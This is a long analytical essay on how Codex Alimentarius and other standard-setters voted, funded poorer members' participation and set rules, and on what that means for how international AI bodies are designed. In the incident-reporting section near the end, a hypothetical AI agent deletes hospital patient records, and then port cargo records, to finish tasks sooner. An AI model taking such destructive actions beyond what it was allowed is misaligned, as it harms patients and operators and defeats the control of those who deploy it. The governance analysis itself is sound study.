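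Poorer countries have done better at winning the elected offices. Kenya's Allan Azegele chaired the 2026 session, and in 2012 the chair came from India and one of the three vice-chairs from Ghana. By comparison, every chair of the Basel Committee up to 2024 came from Europe or New York. But the Commission's chair presides over the final stage, when it's often too late to add new data to a draft.

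### What trade law changed

Before 1995, a government that ignored a Codex standard risked little. It was supposed to notify Codex whether it accepted each standard and explain any differences in its own rules. The WTO agreements then made Codex standards relevant to trade disputes. A national food rule based on a Codex standard now benefits from what the Council of the European Union calls a "presumption of conformity" with trade law, but a stricter rule does not. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the WTO's representative explained at a later Codex session that a government with stricter rules might have to justify them if another country challenged it.

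Suppose Codex allows 2 milligrams of a fungicide per kilogram of mangoes, and a country that buys from Tarsia allows only 0.5. Tarsia can ask that country to justify its stricter limit scientifically. If Codex had settled on 0.5, the importing country could point to the standard, and Tarsia would have a much weaker case. The Codex limit therefore matters to Tarsian growers even if their own government never writes it into law.

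Delegates had noticed the change by July 1995, when the Commission held its first session under the new trade rules. The Commission's report of that session records that France reserved its position on several cereal standards because the WTO might use their optional provisions as a reference. Malaysia objected to a code on shipping edible oils because of its possible effects on trade. Members also complained that the session was too short for the long debates the standards now needed.

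The WTO's role helps poorer exporters, since a small country has little chance of persuading a large one to relax a strict limit. But it also gives rich countries more reason to fight over the wording of Codex standards.

### Growth hormones in 1995

The same session had to decide on residue limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. Europe had banned such hormones since 1988, including in imported meat, while the United States wanted a standard that would support its exports. Spain, speaking for the EU states, asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference later that year. The motion lost by 28 votes to 31. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed by 33 to 29.

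| Year | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the hormone limits | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the bovine somatotropin limits | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Vote on ractopamine in secret | 92 | 41 | – |
| 2012 | Go ahead with a vote on adoption | 68 | 64 | – |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |

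Nobody outside the delegations knows who cast the 33 votes, but the two votes on postponement in 1995 were roll calls, so the report lists how each country voted. Fourteen EU states voted to postpone the hormone decision, as did Norway, Switzerland, Russia, several eastern European countries, Algeria, India, Iraq and Kenya. The United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, China and Japan voted to go ahead, along with every Latin American and Southeast Asian country that took a side. Among African countries, seven voted to go ahead, two voted to postpone and four abstained.

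Poorer countries therefore cast much of the winning vote. Some may merely have followed Washington, but they also had their own reason to want standards based on narrow scientific grounds. An exporter with little bargaining power is safer if importing countries can restrict its food only for reasons that a laboratory can check. At the same session, the Commission adopted four statements of principle that made science the basis of its standards while leaving some room for other factors. The EU states opposed the decision.

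The alliances broke up over the next item, bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Spain again asked for a postponement. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea switched to Spain's side, and Burkina Faso, which had abstained before, joined them. Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom moved the other way, although Spain had proposed the motion on the United Kingdom's behalf. The motion passed by 33 to 31. If one supporter had voted against it, the result would have been a tie, so Burkina Faso's vote mattered as much as Germany's.

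Members had postponed the decision only until their next session, but by 2012 the Commission had still not adopted the somatotropin limits. In 2015, after a third JECFA assessment and what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) called "a mammoth debate", it again decided not to adopt them. The delay began with a two-vote majority and lasted at least 20 years because the Commission preferred to decide by consensus.

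The hormone limits passed but didn't change European law. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding on members and that the ban applied throughout the European Community (Hansard, 1995). The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO and won in 1998, but the EU kept it and accepted retaliatory tariffs.

The European Commission, which had only observer status at Codex, reacted angrily to the ballot. Its representative said that secrecy contradicted the promise of greater transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its part in Codex. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain dissociated themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom from the entire statement. The Community didn't leave, because it had more to lose by letting others write the standards without it. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission changed its rules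 to give member organisations voting rights, and the EU is now a full member.

### Ractopamine in 2012

Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat, and the proposed limits on its residues had been waiting for final adoption since 2010. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), JECFA had answered almost all of the scientific questions, and the remaining opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. That is the view of an American official whose country was a party to the dispute, but the report also describes the procedure in detail.

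Ghana asked for the vote. The EU asked for a secret ballot, although its officials had objected to secrecy 17 years earlier, and members approved the request by 92 to 41. They then agreed to go ahead by 68 to 64 and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

The ballot was secret, so governments' public positions are the only guide to how each voted. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia among the countries that sided with the EU. The result suited exporters in the United States, Brazil and Canada, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The EU had 27 member states at the time, so at least 40 of the 67 votes against must have come from other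 countries. China had voted with the United States in both roll calls in 1995, so the 2012 vote was not necessarily a contest between fixed blocs.

Secret ballots could help poorer countries. Tarsia could vote against the country that buys most of its mangoes without that country finding out and punishing it. The United States threatened to punish some governments before IMO's net-zero vote. But Tarsia's own farmers and consumers couldn't find out how their government voted either. Secrecy probably didn't change the result in 1995, when the winning side was ahead 31 to 28 in the open vote and 33 to 29 in the secret one.

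The narrow majority did little to persuade the losing side. In 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU said that other opponents would also keep their positions and not approve the drug. It argued that standards had to be "universally accepted" to be universally applicable. 3tres3 (2012) reports that EU ministers repeated the complaint in October, regretting that the majority had won "by merely two votes". The American delegation, which was on the winning side, also seemed uneasy, saying that adopting standards by vote should be a rare exception.

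The EU's argument for consensus was partly self-interested, because consensus had let it and its allies hold up the somatotropin limits for 17 years. It had also just tried to keep another growth drug, zilpaterol, off JECFA's list for assessment, arguing that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus on any limit. FAO's legal counsel advised that drugs meeting the written criteria had always gone on the list, and the Commission added zilpaterol. If the EU had succeeded, a large member could have stopped a standard by announcing in advance that it would never agree. Tarsia could make the same announcement, but other members would be less likely to give up on the standard.

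The limits still made it easier for exporting countries to challenge EU and Chinese import bans at the WTO, but they gave the EU and China no reason to comply willingly. If Codex had required a two-thirds majority, as IMO did for its net-zero rule, supporters would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against. They would have had to win over 22 opponents, probably by changing the text.

Attendance also matters when a vote is this close. In 2012, about 40 of Codex's 185 members cast no ballot. Almost every country that attended seems to have voted, so most of those 40 were absent. Two more delegations on the losing side would have tied the vote and three would have defeated the limits, so paying for a few more delegations to travel could have changed the standard.

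### The two trust funds

The idea of paying for attendance goes back at least to 1995, when the Commission asked its staff to study a trust fund to help developing countries take part. An official evaluation in 2002 found that tight budgets kept more than 120 low- and middle-income members from engaging properly. Lewis (2003) reports that FAO and WHO announced a $40 million fund in 2003.

Governments disagreed immediately about who should get the trust fund's money. Some rejected the World Bank's list of poorer countries because they thought it misrepresented their situation, and others wanted to concentrate on the least developed countries. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures* also describes a dispute over private donors. Several delegations would have accepted money from philanthropic foundations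 with no conflict of interest, but non-governmental organisations strongly opposed this. A WHO committee advised against accepting money from companies for the time being. That protected the fund from food companies with an interest in the standards, but left it dependent on governments. The fund needed $500,000 before it could invite applications.

From 2004 to 2015 the first fund paid for 2,359 participants to attend Codex meetings. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund* also reports that between 1,100 and 1,200 people received training. The fund paid for about 197 places a year at meetings, or fewer than two for each of the 120 or so eligible countries, which is a small number given how many committees Codex has.

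WHO and FAO had the first fund evaluated between June 2014 and February 2015, ten and a half years into its planned twelve. The evaluation looked at how the fund had worked and what it had achieved, to help governments decide what should follow (WHO, 2025). In January 2016 the two agencies started a second fund, intended to shift the focus from widening participation to building up the national offices that prepare a country's position. Countries could apply, alone or in groups, for up to three years of support.

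The change made sense because a delegate who arrives with no instructions and no data can vote but can't do much about the draft. With help at home, an official could consult growers, get the health and trade ministries to agree, and send comments before the meeting. But a country with a well-prepared position still needs money to send someone to the meeting to defend it.

The second fund needed $3.3 million a year for 12 years to help every eligible country at least once. Food Safety News reported that it didn't get enough money to carry out its programme as planned. It supported 62 countries, about half as many as had qualified for the first fund.

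### From attendance to a changed standard

Attendance is the easiest result to measure, and it has risen. In 1995 the Commission had so much trouble reaching a quorum that it asked two sets of committees to look for solutions, and 69 countries took part in the ballot on hormones. In 2012, with the first fund running, 143 members took part in the ballot on ractopamine. The fund probably contributed to the increase, but so did a growing membership and the WTO's use of Codex standards, which gave every exporting country a reason to attend.

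Countries that attend still don't take part on equal terms, because their delegations differ in size. The United States sent 24 people to the 2012 session, eight of them from outside government. The average delegation had about three, with 580 representatives from 144 countries and 36 organisations. A large team can follow a working group, negotiate in the corridor and keep someone in the main hall at the same time, while a lone official from Tarsia has to choose between them.

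Codex Alimentarius credits the second fund's projects with helping low- and middle-income countries participate more in proposing new work, presenting national positions and submitting data. These changes would be more valuable than attendance if the projects caused them. But the claim comes from the organisers, and countries that write good applications may be those whose ministries already take Codex seriously. A fairer test would compare grant recipients with similar countries that applied but didn't get a grant.

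Getting data may be the hardest part, as in Tarsia's case, where the committee relied on trials in cooler countries. A residue limit is normally somewhat higher than the residues found in properly treated crops in field trials. Suppose those trials found up to 0.8 milligrams of the fungicide per kilogram, so the committee proposed a limit of 1, while Tarsian mangoes contain 1.5. The mangoes may be perfectly safe to eat, but even with a vote, Tarsia can't show that the limit should be higher without trials of its own.

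In 2013, developing countries also held back stricter limits on lead in fruit juice by objecting that the data behind the limits didn't represent them, according to USDA's *36th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2013). The Commission then asked them to supply data within a year. This is good evidence that poorer members can stop a text, which they couldn't have done by sending comments to the Basel Committee. It's weaker evidence that they can shape one, because a country that couldn't afford to test its juice before the meeting might not be able to afford it in the following year.

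The second fund tried to help with this in July 2025 by supporting training in Zanzibar for East African officials on producing and submitting data. But officials who know how to run a trial still need money for the laboratory, samples and staff.

Poorer countries also have to compete over what Codex works on. In 2026 the EU proposed principles for assessing new food sources and production methods. Members disagreed so much that the Commission didn't approve the work and set up a working group to review existing rules first. India, Panama and Zambia are among the co-chairs, so poorer countries have a part in deciding whether the project goes ahead. The group's written work will be in all the official languages except Chinese, but its online meetings may be in English only, so a Panamanian expert who reads a draft in Spanish may have to argue about it in English.

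### When the money ran out

By November 2025 the second fund was about to close. CABI, an international agricultural organisation, raised the closure at a meeting of the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a partnership that helps poorer countries meet food safety and plant health rules. FAO replied that the partnership couldn't replace the fund, which was specifically meant to strengthen national Codex institutions (STDF, 2026). Codex now describes the fund mostly in the past tense, although it was still publishing results from a project in the Maldives in April 2026.

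FAO proposed an extra $500,000 for Codex itself, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Proposes Budget Increase for Codex Commission as 48th Session Begins* (2025). Even if all of it went to helping poorer members, it would be less than a sixth of what the second fund needed each year.

It's too early to know what most of the 62 countries will keep up without support, but the attendance figures aren't encouraging. About 600 delegates took part in the July 2026 session, slightly more than in 2012, but they came from 119 countries, down from 144, even though joining online should have made it easier for poorer countries to take part. The fall may have other causes, since governments everywhere have been cutting budgets, and the totals don't show which countries stayed away. But if the missing countries are mainly poor, Codex has been losing the members that the funds were supposed to bring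 in.

Some of what the second fund paid for could last longer than a travel grant. A ministry can keep a written procedure or a committee of officials at little cost, and trained staff can teach their successors. But testing food for residues and sending someone to defend the results are recurring expenses. The fund supported a country for three years at most. The ractopamine limits spent two years at the final stage alone, and the somatotropin limits spent at least twenty there, so a country could easily lose its support before Codex decided the question it had applied to work on.

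## How far the three records carry over to AI

Banking, shipping and food have had international standard-setters for decades, while most of the bodies that deal with frontier AI are only a few years old. The membership lists of the AI bodies show how governments have divided so far, but these bodies have no long record of setting standards. Forecasts about an AI safety body therefore have to rely on the three older records, which come from conditions that may not hold for AI. In the older fields, a few states carried out much of the activity that the standards covered, and members controlled things that outsiders needed. The standard-setters could publish the evidence behind a rule without helping anyone do harm, and the largest powers eventually sat in the same bodies.

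### Who belongs to the existing bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, is the closest thing to a club of technical experts. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has some of the world's leading developers, is not a member.

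The Global Partnership on AI, a larger club that promotes responsible AI, has grown from 15 founding members in 2020 to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. But it works from general principles, so joining commits a government to much less than accepting a strict safety rule would.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is made up of experts rather than states. *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025) reports that the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in 2026 and meets in New York in 2027, so every UN member state can discuss evidence that a small group has assembled. Codex divides its work in a similar way, as experts assess a food additive before member states set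 a limit.

Membership lists overstate how many countries do the work. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international efforts to govern AI.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and invited every country to join. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela,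 and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

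After countries sign the agreement, enough of them must also accept it before it takes effect. The official announcements don't give the number required. IMO's founding convention took ten years to collect enough acceptances. China became the first country to ratify the AI agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

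The announcements also leave out the rules on admission and voting. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports only that the agreement covers both subjects and the organisation's structure. Although all countries are invited, WAICO could either admit any state that notifies it, as Codex does for members of its parent agencies, or let existing members vote on each applicant. It could give China one vote, like every other member, or a veto.

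WAICO might set some technical standards. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and making systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, an association of communications authorities to which six of the founders belong. But CCTV News puts capacity building first, through training, technical cooperation and joint research, and reports that membership won't place unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development. Members could easily disagree about whether a limit on dangerous capabilities was necessary.

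### Fifteen instruments on one scale

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI instruments and institutions a month before the signing. They chose prominent examples from Western and like-minded countries, the UN system, regional groups in the Global South, and China, and coded each from a public document.

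For each case they recorded the condition for entry and scored the breadth of membership from 0 for a club to 1 for universal. They also scored how strongly the document emphasised each of various principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1. Their index of orientation adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety. A formalisation score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Eight of the 15 results are below.

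| Instrument or body | Condition for entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's 2023 governance initiative | Open to any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
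| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established multilateral body combines open membership, the absence of a values test and a focus on development. In their coding, only China's own 2023 initiative closely resembles WAICO, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation.

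That conclusion depends on where one draws the line. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to any state, and it scores only half a point below China's initiative, the smallest difference the scoring allows. The index also adds three principles but subtracts only two, so a document that gave all five the strongest possible emphasis would score +1.0 and appear to favour sovereignty and development over rights and safety.

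The researchers, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did the coding themselves. They acknowledge that other readers might score some cases differently and that they haven't formally tested whether this happens. They coded WAICO from China's description of what it would be, but coded several of the other cases from finished legal texts. WAICO's formalisation score of 1 is out of date because governments have since signed a founding agreement.

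Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, which fits the signatories so far. That was fairly safe to predict, because reports had already described the invitees' regions. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which looks right too, although Brazil and Serbia had joined the Partnership before they signed. Finally, they expected WAICO to set no political condition for entry, which can't be checked without the admission rule.

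Guey and colleagues don't discuss a gap in the coding that matters more for an AI safety body. All eight instruments that lean towards rights and safety restrict entry in some way, and none of the four open to any state leans that way. A universal body devoted mainly to frontier safety would therefore be new. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to create one, and Singapore's proposal and the Bridgetown summit suggest some demand. But many governments may want other things from an open organisation, such as training and cheaper technology.

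### Is frontier AI still in a few hands?

The Basel Committee's members account for over 90% of global banking assets, and seven flag States register more than half of the world's fleet. Frontier model training is also concentrated in a few countries, which have most of the necessary chips, data centres and engineers.

Open-weight models complicate the comparison. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. A ship has to call at a port and a bank needs a licence, but a copied model needs neither. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the developer can't recall the copies.

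Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help plan an attack on a water system, and in October an open-weight model catches up. A club of the states with leading developers could control access to that ability for those nine months. After that, control would depend on every country where somebody ran a copy.

But only a few companies can decide to publish such a model, because a company normally has to train a powerful model before it can publish one. A rule about which models developers may release therefore needs the agreement of only a few governments. Tarsia may have thousands of people who run open-weight models but no company that the release rule would bind.

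Open weights therefore weaken the case for a club that regulates how people use AI, but there is still a good case for a small group that regulates their release. That group would have to include China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. It would also have to add members as training a model to a given level became cheaper.

### What members could withhold

Outsiders follow Basel and IMO rules largely because they want loans, licences or the use of ports. An AI body's members might be able to withhold advanced chips, the best models or access to their markets.

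Access to models may not be worth much as a reward if countries can get similar models cheaply or free elsewhere. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. China was offering cheap or free models, and as the summit ended its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI organisation (Stan (2026), *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

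Suppose the best American model is worth 10 a year to Tarsia, a free Chinese one is worth 8, and the safety rules of an American-led club would cost Tarsia 3. If the American model were the only one available, Tarsia would join and come out 7 ahead. With the Chinese model available, Tarsia does better by staying out, because it gets 8 without following the club's rules. The club's influence depends on how much better its members' models are than the free alternative, and here the difference of 2 is less than the 3 that the rules would cost.

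Chips are harder to replace than models. But *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology controls haven't effectively stopped the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Written for the World Internet Conference, the report favours a system centred on the UN, and many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes that have an interest in ending the controls. Even if it is right about the spread of existing models, a shortage of chips could slow the training of new ones, which matters more to a club concerned with the frontier.

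Market access gives members some power over a developer that sells its models abroad. A developer that gives a model away has fewer sales to lose, though it may still want foreign customers for its paid services.

The Basel Committee had an advantage that an AI club might lack, since a bank in a poor country could hardly avoid lenders that cared about Basel ratios. In AI, the United States and China offer competing technology. If both backed the same standard, Tarsia would have few alternatives. If they backed different ones, each could attract countries by asking less of them. A country could also adopt the standard on paper without applying it, as Angola did with its banking rules.

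### Can members share what their tests find?

The evidence for a limit on AI may be dangerous to publish. Codex, by contrast, can publish the trials behind a residue limit, because data on fungicide levels in mangoes doesn't help anyone poison them. The Basel Committee can publish its formulas while supervisors keep individual banks' data private.

An institute that tests whether a model can help someone make a toxin could safely publish an outline of its method, but it would have to keep the model's answers secret because they might contain working instructions. The questions are also risky to publish, because they may reveal which steps an attacker would find hardest. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on them without making it any safer.

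Even a one-line result can help an attacker. If the institute announces that a certain open-weight model gives good advice on toxins, the attacker learns which model to download. With a closed model, the institute can delay publishing until the developer has added safeguards.

Members could share methods and many results widely but would have to restrict the most dangerous details, so outsiders would have to take some results on trust. Developing countries delayed Codex limits on lead in fruit juice by objecting that the data didn't represent them. They could object only because they knew where the data came from. If a secret AI test contained questions only in English, Tarsia's officials might never find out. A few experts from outside the club could examine the questions under secrecy rules, but their governments would still have to rely on their word.

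### Would the United States and China sit together?

The United States and China already sit together in all three of the older bodies. Both vote at Codex, both have shipping-services seats on IMO's Council, and China joined the United States on the Basel Committee in 2009. The United States kept its seat at Codex even after it left WHO. The two rivals can evidently share a technical body when each has something to gain from it.

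The United States and China belong to different specialised AI bodies. The United States is a member of the network of safety institutes, which doesn't include China. China leads WAICO, and the United States isn't among the signatories named in the official accounts. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to both countries, but it doesn't write technical standards.

Other countries could connect the two groups. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia signed the WAICO agreement and belong to the Basel Committee, though Russia can't attend its meetings. According to CCTV News, WAICO's members can still cooperate with anyone else. Researchers from the two groups can also work together, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge did in co-leading the World Internet Conference report, though they didn't have to commit their governments to anything.

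Whether the United States and China would join the same AI body probably depends on what it does. Neither gains if a criminal group uses an open-weight model to make a weapon. A shared standard for preventing that would be somewhat like the collision rules at sea, which every captain wants the others to follow. But each government might gain by training a stronger model than the other's, so a limit on training would give both a reason to cheat. They might also refuse a limit they couldn't check, and to check it, inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable secrets in either country.

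Countries that belong to the same body won't necessarily agree on a standard. The United States and China both belong to IMO, and when they took opposite sides on its net-zero rule in 2025, the organisation postponed the decision.

### Club or universal membership, task by task

People who propose an international AI body may have very different work in mind. Natorski describes a survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 such proposals. The possible functions include building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing the benefits of AI. The same membership rule may not suit all of these functions.

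The table is the author's inference from the records of the three older bodies and the conditions above.

| Task | Reason for a club | Reason for universal membership | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Few institutes have the staff and access to models, and tests soon go out of date | Tests in a few languages miss failures in others | Club, narrowly |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Few states have developers that a limit would bind | States without developers have no company to protect | Club, if it includes the United States and China |
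| Incident reports | Companies may admit more to a few trusted agencies | The same model can fail in any country | Universal |
| Secret evaluation results | Each extra recipient might leak them | Outsiders can't check results they haven't seen | Club |
| Help for poorer states | A few donors can agree on spending sooner | Recipients know what they lack | Universal |

Speed is the main reason to let a club write test methods. Codex's limits on ractopamine, a livestock drug, waited for years at the final stage before members adopted them in 2012. An AI test could become useless in that time. The institutes in the international network have already agreed on guidance for outside evaluators, but they need help from other countries to find failures in languages their staff don't speak. Tarsia could send them test questions without having a vote, but it could do little if the institutes ignored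 the questions.

A limit on dangerous capabilities works only if the countries where AI developers are based apply it. Tarsia's vote can't make the United States or China comply, just as a majority at Codex couldn't make Europe accept beef treated with hormones. But a club limited to those countries has a serious weakness, because every member might have a leading developer to protect. Regulators in the Basel negotiations tended to defend their country's largest banks. In an AI club, some governments might hear from only two or three companies.

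Including both great powers could also weaken the standard. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the United States would accept a standard as high as 7 and China would accept no more than 4. A club that decides by consensus could then go no higher than 4. An American-led club without China could adopt 7, but its people would still be exposed to any open-weight model that a Chinese company released under a weaker rule. A Chinese-led club would have the same problem if the positions were reversed. A common standard of 4 may protect people better than a standard of 7 that covers only half of the leading developers, depending on how strict the excluded government would be by itself.

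Incident reports become more useful as more countries send them. Suppose an AI agent in a Tarsian hospital deletes patient records to finish a task sooner, and a week later the same model deletes cargo records at a port in another country. Either case alone might look like a local software fault, but someone who read both reports would suspect the model. Zeng and colleagues cite figures from an OECD monitor showing that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and more attention to its failures. A common definition of an incident would make the numbers easier to interpret.

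Companies may be reluctant to report a failure if every government, including their rivals' governments, will read about it. Some reports will describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. A small group of agencies could receive the full details first and send a summary to all members once the developer had fixed the fault. If a model's weights were public, waiting for a complete fix would make little sense, and members might need a warning straight away.

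Sharing secret evaluation results calls for a smaller club than any other task, and quite possibly one with different members. The United States might show the United Kingdom how a model helped a tester break into a power grid, but it probably wouldn't show China. Yet a club that set limits on dangerous capabilities would need China as a member. The United States and China might avoid sharing the details by each running an agreed test on its own developers' models and exchanging only the scores. They would then have to trust each other's scores or let an outsider repeat part of the test.

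Universal membership would let the poorer states that need help decide what to ask for. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did. But they scored the emphasis in documents, which doesn't guarantee funding for facilities such as laboratories.

Equal votes don't attract donors either. Codex is open to nearly every country, yet its second trust fund never received enough money for its planned programme. WAICO may do better if China, which hosts the organisation and wants it to succeed, pays for much of the work. Its poorer members would then depend heavily on China, and if they also relied on China for computing power and training, they might hesitate to support a safety limit that it opposed.
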